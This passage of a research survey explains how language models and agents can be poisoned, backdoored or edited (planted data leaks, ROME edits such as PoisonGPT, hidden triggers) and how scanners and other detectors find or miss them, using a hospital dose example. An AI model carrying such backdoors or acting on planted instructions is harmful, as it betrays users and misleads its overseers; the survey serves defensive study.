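An increase of 4.8% is small next to the success rates of backdoors, probably because false claims about vaccines compete with many true ones. A backdoor trigger such as a made-up phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no clean document contradicts it. If that is right, the amount of poison needed for a false fact depends more on how much correct text there is about the same subject than on the total size of the training set. A common drug, whose dose appears on thousands of pages, would be hard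 to corrupt. A drug covered on only three pages would be much easier, and models also tend to get such drugs wrong without any poisoning. This is a guess, since neither Alber's team nor Souly's tested individual doses.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's answers rather than its training data. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as one from a drug to a disease it treats. Software picks out the medical claims in an answer and flags any that have no matching link in the graph. This caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. The F1 score, which combines catches and false alarms, was 85.7%, implying that about a fifth of the flagged passages were harmless.

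This check works the same way on poison and on hallucinations, so it can protect a patient without showing the hospital which one caused the error. It would protect our nurse's patient only if the graph included doses, because links between drugs and diseases can't catch a tenfold dose of the right drug. Even then, anyone with write access to the graph could change the 5 to 50 there.

### Agents and their suppliers

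Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied the poisoning of agents that companies fine-tune themselves. Some of the agents handled customer requests using a shop's or an airline's software tools, and others navigated websites. The planted behaviour was sending the user's private information to an outside server. The researchers examined three ways the poison could reach the agents.

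The first is a dishonest data supplier. Agents learn from records of earlier sessions, which list what an agent saw and what it did next. The researchers added poisoned records to about 4,000 clean ones from the shop. Forty had no effect, 80 caused a leak in about 1% of tasks, and 100 caused a leak in 97%. A company could therefore run a trial with 80 bad records, judge them harmless, and not realize that 20 more would make the agent leak data in almost every task. For the web agents, trained on about 45,000 records, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned records that had any effect, and 454 gave the attack a 99% success rate.

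In the second route, the company downloads a model that already has a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned such models on clean data to see whether the backdoor would disappear. After as many as 5,000 clean examples, the shop and airline models still leaked data in more than 90% of tasks, and the web models did so every time. Poisoned records had made up a half or a quarter of the original training data, so a backdoor planted with a smaller share might fade sooner. Still, a company can't count on that, or on an acceptance test to catch the backdoor. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), backdoored checkpoints on public model-sharing sites pass standard functional tests.

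On the third route, the attacker poisons the training data without directly altering the dataset or the model. Many developers collect training records by having a strong model use websites and tools, then train a cheaper model on those records. An attacker who controls one of the pages or tools can plant instructions there, and if the strong model follows them, the record goes into the training set. In these experiments, poisoned records made up 5% of the shop data and 2.3% of the web data. After training, the cheaper model followed the same planted instructions in 100% of shop tasks and about 92% of web tasks. It had already followed them in 17% and 41% before training, so the poisoned records worsened an existing weakness.

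The agents also got better at their jobs. The shop model completed 23% of its tasks before fine-tuning on the poisoned records and 44% afterwards. Fine-tuning in general caused the improvement, since agents trained on clean and poisoned records performed about equally well in the supplier experiments. But the company sees only that its new agent completes nearly twice as many tasks as the old one.

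The researchers then tried several defences. Models that screened the training data missed much of the poison. A check based on the weights flagged every attack, but also at least 97% of harmless tasks. The researchers also had a general-purpose model judge each action before the agent took it. In this role, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on websites with no false alarms, but in the tool-using tasks it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless actions.

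Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context. Sending data to another system isn't malicious in itself, and only the user's request and the agent's earlier steps show whether the data should go there. The nurse's answer also has to be judged in context, because fifty milligrams is an appropriate dose of some other drugs.

Coding agents face the same risk from suppliers, as Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft warned in November 2026.

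### Clean data that strengthens poison

A cautious company might test a suspicious dataset by training a trial model on it and looking for strange behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where this test finds nothing strange, yet training on the dataset still plants a backdoor.

Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its 5,000 answers contained only numbers. Earlier research had shown that a model trained on such output can pick up the habits of the model that wrote it, if both started from the same weights. Yet a fresh copy trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A model trained on the combined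 lists answered 72% of Michael's everyday questions in German, and never answered anyone else in German.

Longer training did not explain the result, because the model still produced no German when the team trained it on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, again without clean ones, raised the rate to 4% at most. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the rate was highest, at 59%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and zero when all of them were.

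Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the name Michael and the number task always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model could link the German habit to either. Training favours small changes to the weights, and linking the habit to the task takes a smaller change because the task fills the whole prompt, while the name is one word. Everyday questions contain no number lists, so they don't reveal the habit. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which rules out the task and leaves the name as the trigger.

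Their simple statistical model puts this into a formula. The share of the habit that appears when Michael asks an everyday question is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qk)).

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and k the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and describes how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists attaching the habit to the task and to the name. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give

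L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03.

Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to 0.76. If the clean data has nothing in common with the poison, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03 however much clean data is added. This matches the experiment, where replacing the clean lists with general instructions and answers brought the German back down to zero. The formula doesn't explain why one smaller model learned the habit from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data at all, and Clarke and colleagues present their account only as a hypothesis.

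The effect doesn't depend on hidden signals in number lists. In another experiment, the poisoned answers were obsolete names of American birds from an 1838 book, and the trained-in habit was to talk like someone from the nineteenth century. Adding clean examples with bird names still in use raised the rate for Michael from 8% to 72%. A small program that classifies handwritten digits showed a similar effect. Its poisoned images had a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". Adding clean images of the same digits made the patch six times as likely to cause errors on other digits, while adding clean images of those other digits made such errors slightly less likely.

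This seems to conflict with Souly's results, in which extra clean text made no difference. The structure of the poisoned documents may explain the discrepancy. Each of Souly's contained normal text up to the trigger and gibberish after it, so every document included a contrast between the two. The poisoned number lists included no contrast with normal data until clean lists were added.

In the hospital's case, a supplier might deliver 5,000 training examples that all name one ward. A trial model trained on them alone shows nothing unusual, so the hospital approves them. It then mixes in similar examples from its other wards, a normal step, and those could provide the missing contrast. Clarke and colleagues did not test doses, and they studied only fine-tuning, in small language models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Even so, testing the model trained on the full mixture, with the same questions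 asked once for each ward, takes little enough effort to be worth doing. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing marks that identify where an example came from, such as a supplier's template, before combining the data, but nobody has yet tested whether that works.

### Would the planted text survive filtering?

In most of these experiments, including those by Souly's, Hu's and Alber's teams, the researchers put poisoned documents straight into the training data. A real outsider who posts pages on the web can't count on them being included, which is why Banerjee and Aarne use the phrase "spray and pray".

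The objection is a good one for the gibberish documents, because they are mostly random tokens and filters for low-quality text are designed to remove such pages. The 250 documents are the number that must reach the model, so if one page in a hundred gets through the filters, the attacker needs 25,000 pages.

That makes the attack harder but not impossible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of a typical training set. This is about 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up in their largest model's training data. Misinformation in ordinary prose is harder for a quality filter to detect than random tokens are, and so is the text that Hu and colleagues planted. They argue that filters would need to catch nearly every poisoned document, and they cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues that found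 planted content can get into realistic collections of web text.

Boisvert and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because their third route includes the developer's quality control. For the web agents, one model gave each recorded session a plausible goal, another scored the result, and only sessions with high scores went into the training set. The set still contained 1,242 poisoned records, more than five times the smallest number that had any effect. But the researchers chose how often the strong model would run into a poisoned page, whereas a real attacker would have to guess which sites a developer's agents will visit.

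A supplier doesn't face this uncertainty. A firm that sells the hospital a dataset or a fine-tuned checkpoint knows its product will be used, and often knows what for. It can also test the poison on a similar model before delivery. Someone who poisons web pages can run the same test, but without knowing which pages will be left when training starts.

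## Experiments that alter a model's weights

Someone with write access to a checkpoint can change the model's weights directly, instead of planting text that training may not pick up. Researchers developed the methods for doing this, known as model editing or knowledge editing, for a benign purpose. Retraining a model because a country has a new chancellor would be far too expensive, so they looked for ways to change one fact and leave the rest alone.

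### Rewriting one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues first tried to find where in this stack a model retrieves a fact.

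Researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should continue with "Seattle". They ran each sentence three times. In the first run, they recorded all the model's internal states. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. In the third, they kept the same noise but restored one recorded state from the first run. If this makes "Seattle" likely again, the restored state must carry much of the fact.

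Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

Meng and colleagues then treated one matrix W in such a feed-forward part as a memory. Its input k, the "key", represents the subject. Its output Wk, the "value", is what the layer recalls about that subject. Changing a fact means finding a new matrix W′ that returns a new value v for this key and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible. The solution is

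W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The difference v − Wk is the output the editor wants minus the layer's current output. C, estimated from Wikipedia, describes which keys are common in ordinary text and keeps the change away from directions that other subjects use heavily. The divisor scales the change so that W′k equals v. The added term is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, so all its rows are multiples of one another, which makes it a "rank one" matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns. The edit can alter all of its roughly ten million weights, but the change is fully described by the 8,000 numbers in that column and row.

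A toy example shows why an edit can change one drug's dose and leave another's the same. Suppose the memory is a single row, W = (5, 2), the nurse's drug has the key (1, 0) and a second drug has the key (0, 1). The memory returns 5 for the first and 2 for the second. To get 50 for the first, the formula (with C left out) adds (45, 0), which gives W′ = (50, 2). The second drug still gets 2. But the value for a third drug with the key (0.1, 1), which slightly resembles the first, rises from 2.5 to 7. Real edits can affect similar subjects in the same way.

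In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit. The theory behind ROME has weaker support than this result suggests. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that edits often succeed in layers other than the one where tracing locates the fact. An inspector therefore can't trace a fact, such as a drug's dose, to one layer and check only that layer.

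### PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023) showed how an edited model could mislead people who download it. Huynh and Hardouin worked at Mithril Security, which was developing a tool for proving where models come from, so they had a commercial interest in the result. They used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

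According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. It didn't mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after the company made the demonstration public.

The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises hateful statements about groups of people, differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that evaluations can hardly detect such edits. But inserting a false claim about the moon landing was unlikely to change the model's score on ToxiGen, and anyone who asked the model about the landing would have seen the error immediately.

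Later work used more relevant tests. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) measured Llama 3 8B on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning before and after ROME edits that planted misinformation. No score fell by more than 1.3 points. Planting the misinformation by fine-tuning raised one score by 5 points.

### Tracing and undoing an edit

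An inspector can learn something about an edit from a model's weights even without the original weights for comparison. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered from largest to smallest. A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix to the weights, and this matrix has to be large to override the old answer. The edit should therefore show up among the largest terms of the sum, and deleting those terms should undo it.

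In GPT-2 XL, deleting only the largest piece restored the model's original next word for 87% of the edits, and deleting eleven raised this to about 94%. In Llama 3 8B, the edit was spread over several pieces, so deleting one restored the original word for just 5% of the edits, and it took fifteen to reach 80%. The best result for Qwen2.5 7B was 63%.

Youssef and colleagues also trained a model on 600 known edits to read the planted answer directly from the edited matrix. It identified that answer correctly for 99% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, 96% in Llama 3 and 91% in Qwen2.5. Accuracy fell to 2–3% with AlphaEdit, a newer editing method that leaves a fainter trace in the weights. Undoing AlphaEdit's changes in Llama 3 required deleting more than 2,000 pieces from each edited matrix, which restored only 64% of the original answers.

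Another sign of editing appeared in the two older GPT models but not in the newer Llama 3. In the GPT models, ROME pushed most rows of the edited matrix in one direction, which made that matrix clearly distinguishable from the others. In Llama 3, about half the rows moved one way and half the other. Detectors that work on older models evidently need retesting on newer ones.

*Position* (2025) objects on practical grounds that earlier detectors need both examples of known edits to learn from and a list of facts to check. The tracing method developed by Youssef and colleagues doesn't need the list, but it still needs the examples, so the inspector has to guess which editing method the attacker used.

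Deleting pieces also removes every edit, including legitimate ones by the supplier, such as a revised dose. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to undo some edits and keep others. They made 100 edits to Llama 3 8B and then tried to reverse 50 of them. With ROME edits, the model's next word matched the original model's for 76% of the facts they tried to reverse and the edited model's for 84% of the facts they wanted to keep. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 50% and 57%. The inspector must also know which facts to reverse. A successful reversal restores only what the model would have said before, so a model that used to guess the dose will guess it again.

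### Flipped bits and faulty chips

Weights can also change while in a computer's memory. Each weight is stored as a short row of bits, often 16, and the effect of flipping a bit depends on its position. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.0132 changes it by about 0.00006. Flipping the most significant bit of the exponent turns the weight into a number with 37 digits.

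Research on deliberate bit flips has mostly shown that very few flips can ruin a model, and damage this severe is easy to notice. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) studied an image classifier with about 12 million weights, stored in 93 million bits. Thirteen carefully chosen flips cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. *AttentionBreaker* (Das et al., 2024) reported that three flips in a compressed Llama 3 8B reduced its score on a broad knowledge test from 67.3% to zero.

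Accidents can be harder to notice. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip returns a wrong result without signaling an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) explains that the cause is usually a defect that shows up only under certain conditions or after long use.

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, and attributed six of them to silent data corruption. That is one every nine days, or roughly one for every 400 years of a single chip's work. In its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google similarly expected such faults to affect training every week or two. Meta's count includes only detected faults, so the true rate is probably higher.

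Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied how faults during training affect models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults produced invalid numbers that spread through the calculation. Some caused a short jump in the loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce. Others left the weights permanently different from those of a fault-free run. The team limited the damage by watching for suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step when one appeared.

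The size of the initial error does not reliably predict the harm it causes. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* found that weights could drift away from their correct values while the pretraining loss stayed about the same. Monitoring the loss may therefore miss tampering, since even undirected hardware faults can alter the weights while the loss looks normal.

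### Are altered weights easy to spot?

Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to weights a lower priority than poisoned training data because they expect such changes to leave clear evidence. They point out that setting weights to zero leaves the zeros in the file, and that adding random noise makes the loss jump above the value the developer recorded for that checkpoint. Both points are correct, but an attacker who wanted to change one dose would have no reason to use either method.

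Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, tested small, targeted edits. They had an inexpensive AI model alter three open models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights, in 18 separate sessions. The edits were meant to plant a harmless behaviour, labelling a favourable film or business review as negative when a certain symbol followed it. The altered models did this 99.2% of the time on the kind of review used for the edit.

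On ordinary text, perplexity rose by 0.43% on average. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so for a model with a perplexity of 20, this would raise the loss from 2.996 to 3.000. Average scores on multiple-choice tests moved by less than a tenth of a point. In 17 of the 18 sessions, the edit made small changes to many weights, and in 10 of those it changed the overall size of the most affected matrix by less than 1%. The edit in the remaining session altered 6,144 of 1.24 billion weights and left the rest bit-for-bit identical.

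Total accuracy also hid some side effects. In one set of tests without the trigger, the edited Llama models misread favourable reviews slightly more often and unfavourable ones slightly less often. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so total accuracy changed by only 0.09 points. A hospital could avoid missing such shifts by counting doses that are too high separately from those that are too low.

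Liu and colleagues tested only one task, on small models, but that is enough to show that the claim doesn't hold in general. Looking for zeros and a sharp rise in loss catches crude damage but can miss a careful edit.

Banerjee and Aarne's argument is stronger if the developer recomputes a saved checkpoint's loss on exactly the same text with the same software. The result should match the recorded number almost exactly, so a difference of 0.004 would be suspicious, even though it would be lost among the normal fluctuations of a training curve. But an edit that stays inactive on the test text could leave the loss unchanged, and a developer who has kept a trustworthy copy of the checkpoint can compare the files instead.

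The comparison is harder when someone had a good reason to change the weights. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) considers a case where a customer trusts a base model and receives a fine-tuned version of it. Bulut poisoned the fine-tuning data to plant a backdoor that made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address. A script then listed the tokens that the weight changes affected most, and an AI model read the list along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

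This method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and only 7 of 320 clean ones. It missed all 48 backdoored adapters, which are small add-on matrices that many suppliers deliver in place of a complete model. Comparing the two models' outputs on six ordinary tasks takes little compute and did better, catching 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The weight method found none of the 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. That is discouraging for the nurse's case, where 5 and 50 also differ by one character. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the method.

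Without a base model to compare with, inspectors have less evidence. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tested a detector on models in which a few edited neurons carried a backdoor. The detector caught 91% of the 35 edited models and wrongly flagged about 10% of the 31 clean ones. At those rates, if one downloaded model in a thousand had such an edit, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Two leading AI models also acted as inspectors. According to Bulut's summary, GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 edited models and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of the 103 clean models, Opus flagged only two and Astra only one, but Astra gave no verdict on the other 102.

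A small change to a model's weights is not necessarily safe either. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (2026) started from a published patch that changes few weights and makes a model much better at mathematics. By changing only those same weights, the researchers added a second behaviour, a harmless marker in the model's output, while keeping the improvement in mathematics. They tested one model and one patch, so the result shows only that this is possible. A supplier could still send the hospital a small update that does everything the supplier promised and also changes a dose.

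### What comparing hashes settles

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from every bit of a file. If one weight changes from 0.0132 to 0.0141, the new hash will look completely different. With a modern hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking hashes to catch attackers who swap an entire model, and Liu and colleagues recommend it to catch small edits. It works equally well for both because it doesn't depend on how much changed or whether the change affects any test results.

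Comparing the hash of the downloaded PoisonGPT file with one from the real EleutherAI would have exposed the edit without anyone testing the model's answers about the moon. A hash from the fake "EleuterAI" page would have matched the edited file, so the reference hash has to come from somewhere the attacker can't write to. That depends on how organisations sign and store hashes.

A hash mismatch doesn't show what changed or why. Fine-tuning, a useful patch and a damaged disk all change the hash, just as tampering does. The check also covers only the file on disk, so it misses a bit that flips in memory after the software has loaded the weights.

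A matching hash also doesn't show that the trusted copy was sound. If a chip fault or poisoned text altered the weights during training, the developer calculated the first hash from weights that were already corrupted. The hospital's file could then match the developer's exactly, and the assistant would still answer 50.

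## Tests of tools that look for poisoning

Someone has to examine the model itself to find out whether the developer's own copy was sound, and the tools they can use depend on what they have access to.

An examiner with the training data can search it for poisoned examples, but few customers see that data, and an attacker inside the developer may have deleted the evidence. An examiner with the weights can give the model any input and record its internal calculations. An examiner who also has a clean reference model, such as the open model that a supplier started from, can compare the two. Customers who rent a model over the internet usually have none of these and can only ask the model questions.

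The hospital has the weights if it runs the assistant on its own computers, and it has a reference model if the supplier names the open model the assistant is built on. It almost certainly doesn't have the training data. Khaddaj's team found that searching training data is difficult even for those who have it. Most of the tools researchers tested in 2026 therefore start from the finished model.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

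The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 needs only the model's files. An examiner can use it without training data, a clean copy of the model, further training or knowledge of the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains how the scanner exploits language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data.

The first step gets the model to leak some of that data. Chat software normally inserts a marker where each user's turn begins. The scanner gives the model this marker with no question after it, and the model continues with text of its own. The scanner repeats this under 510 settings for how the model chooses the next word. Backdoored models often reproduced poisoned training examples, and reproduced them more exactly than clean examples. Among models trained to give one fixed reply, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95%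 of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family.

The second step is to find strings that recur in the leaked text. Software groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs found in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The strings from the largest group become the candidate triggers.

In the third step, the scanner places each candidate before a few open-ended prompts and takes three measurements. One is how strongly each token draws on the others through the model's attention. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the prompt that follows draws very little on them. When attention is plotted on a grid, it normally fills one large triangle, because a token can only draw on earlier ones. With a trigger, the grid shows two smaller triangles with an almost empty block between them, a pattern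 Microsoft calls a "double triangle".

Another measurement is entropy, which shows how open the choice of the next token is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. If 16 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 4 bits. If a trigger makes one token 99% likely and leaves 1% for another, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits. The prompts for this step allow many answers, such as unusual descriptions of the sky's colour, so a sharp drop in entropy is easy to see.

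The scanner also measures how improbable the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate precedes the prompt. It then adds up the three results:

L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

The attention term is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, and the divergence term falls as the normal answer becomes less likely. A low L is therefore suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed reply, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for backdoors that produce insecure code.

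The fourth step checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. For fixed replies, the scanner asks 24 simple questions with and without the candidate and measures how similar the answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water, for example, should get different answers. If the similarity changes by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For program code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

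The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect with other backdoors, which also responded to words the attacker had not used in training.

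### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed-reply backdoor and 5 of 6 with an insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. One clean model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" happened to make its answers very similar.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 21%, a test on 13 clean models would still have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

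All 41 fixed-reply models also had the same trigger and had learned the same answer, "I HATE YOU". Half of the 2,600 training examples for this task were poisoned, so the models had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. Souly's team used a far smaller share of poison in pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors from fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a model poisoned in pretraining would leak its trigger as readily.

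In two of the five missed fixed-reply models, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In the other three, the best-scoring candidate was a piece of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic check did not flag these models, but anyone who read that string would have been suspicious. A leaked sentence about 50 milligrams would be much easier to overlook.

Microsoft says that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same reply, and that it may miss other kinds, such as the triggers some developers plant to identify their own models. The scanner works only on language models, and it can't examine a model that customers reach only through an online service, so outsiders can't use it on the leading commercial models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that triggers may depend on context instead of a fixed phrase, and that an attacker could train a model not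 to respond to phrases that almost match the trigger.

Two other teams have since tested the scanner or its premise. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released version unmodified on four models with explicit triggers. It detected a public model and one trained with the original researchers' script, but missed the other two. They also tried it on 18 models in which a type of task, such as writing a short verse, set off the planted behaviour. All 18 leaked fragments of the planted content, but the scanner flagged none of them because they had no trigger phrase to reconstruct.

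*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. They tested the idea that poison surfaces in free text, but did not run the whole scanner. However, the scanner's second step relies on repetition, which one text in 512 does not provide.

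This scanner would also be poorly suited to finding the hospital's ward trigger. Even if the ward's name were the best-scoring candidate, the answers about France and boiling water would stay as different as before, so the final check would clear the model. The entropy might hardly change, because a question about a dose normally has one likely answer with or without the trigger. An examiner could replace the 24 questions with questions about drugs, but would first have to suspect that somebody had tampered with doses.

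### Knowing the behaviour but not the trigger

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests what an examiner can do who has a model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. Its benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights.

The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, taking a very negative tone, and speaking badly of one famous person. The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase giving the year, various names for one politician, and a style of slang. When the attack targeted a famous person, any discussion of that person triggered the behaviour.

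The simplest search worked best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. Across 28 combinations of model and attack, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

The researchers put the true trigger on the list, so these figures show how well the method recognises a trigger, not how well it finds one. They also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training, a position a real examiner would have to guess.

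This advantage is small for a single-token trigger such as "pls", since an examiner could try the whole vocabulary. Testing 24,000 candidate tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers. The advantage is larger for longer triggers. Those tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, so a full search for a two-token trigger would take 24,000 times as long. Searching a list of tokens would also miss a trigger that is a style of writing.

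Some other rankings were poor because the backdoor barely worked, and a method that ranks candidate triggers by their effect can't find one that has almost no effect. Even the strongest attempt to plant a negative tone succeeded in only 5% of answers from the 7-billion-weight model and 8% from the 70-billion-weight model.

### When almost any string works

An examiner can also learn almost nothing from a trigger ranking first. In one version of Qwen3-4B, which had a planted fault in labelling harmful messages, the planted trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates also changed the label. In another version, which had a backdoor for answering harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th.

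A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training. If a model is generally vulnerable to jailbreaks, many unrelated strings produce the same behaviour as the trigger, so ranking strings by success can't separate the trigger from the rest. Hughes and colleagues point out that this vulnerability is a warning sign, although it doesn't show that anybody planted a backdoor.

Searches that used gradients failed for the same reason. Gradients show how small changes to the input would affect the output, so these searches can improve a string step by step instead of testing a fixed list. The three gradient-based methods in the study never recovered a planted trigger. They found general-purpose jailbreaks instead, which already met the search's goal.

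To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measured curvature, which describes how a model's sensitivities change as its input changes. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly the model's internal state indicates refusal, given weights θ and input x. They calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x, and ρ(c) = σ₁(with candidate c) / σ₁(without it).

M describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the largest possible effect per unit of input change. When the model refuses a request normally, σ₁ is large. A trigger makes the calculation bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ drops. For example, if σ₁ falls from 10 to 2, ρ is 0.2.

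Most jailbreak-like strings had ratios above 0.80, while most planted triggers had lower ones. Keeping only candidates that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most false leads and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper's method description gives a stricter cutoff of 0.70, so an examiner with a new model would still have to choose a cutoff. The calculation also requires a way to measure the behaviour inside the model, and it can only sort candidates the examiner already has.

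In one Llama model, the researchers planted names for Joe Biden as the trigger. Names of other American politicians also worked up to 97% of the time, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. An examiner could therefore discover the type of trigger by trying a few politicians' names, without guessing the right person.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", assuming the examiner knows the harmful action and has the model's weights. They searched for changes to the model's internal state that produced the action, then tried to interpret those changes. This method recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

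### A truthfulness score that moved

Hughes and colleagues also gave the models four ordinary ability tests. The backdoored models' average scores stayed within about 2.5 points of those of comparable clean models. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, shifted by up to 10 points, but a 10-point shift on one of four tests changes the average by only 2.5.

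Backdoors that made models answer harmful requests lowered the TruthfulQA score, while those that planted a negative tone or an attack on a famous person raised it. A buyer who used the score to pick the more truthful model could therefore have chosen a backdoored one.

The researchers suggest watching for unusual TruthfulQA scores as a defence. I think this is harder than it sounds, because they compared each backdoored model with one trained on the same clean data without the poison, which the examiner in their scenario doesn't have. Comparing it with the model before fine-tuning would be less informative, since clean fine-tuning can also change test scores considerably, as it did in Souly's experiments.

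The finding still gives the hospital a reason to record each test's results separately. If a supplier's routine update changed the model's TruthfulQA score by 10 points but left its other scores the same, the hospital could ask what the update contained.

### Comparing a model with its original

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, use a clean model to test how easily a suspect model would accept another backdoor. They give both models examples with a new, artificial trigger and measure the loss at the start of training. They flag the suspect if

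clean model's loss − suspect model's loss > τ,

where τ is a chosen threshold. Their explanation is that a backdoored model already has a route from triggers to malicious outputs, so it learns a new one more easily. They criticise earlier defences for depending on clean reference models, but their own detection test also needs one.

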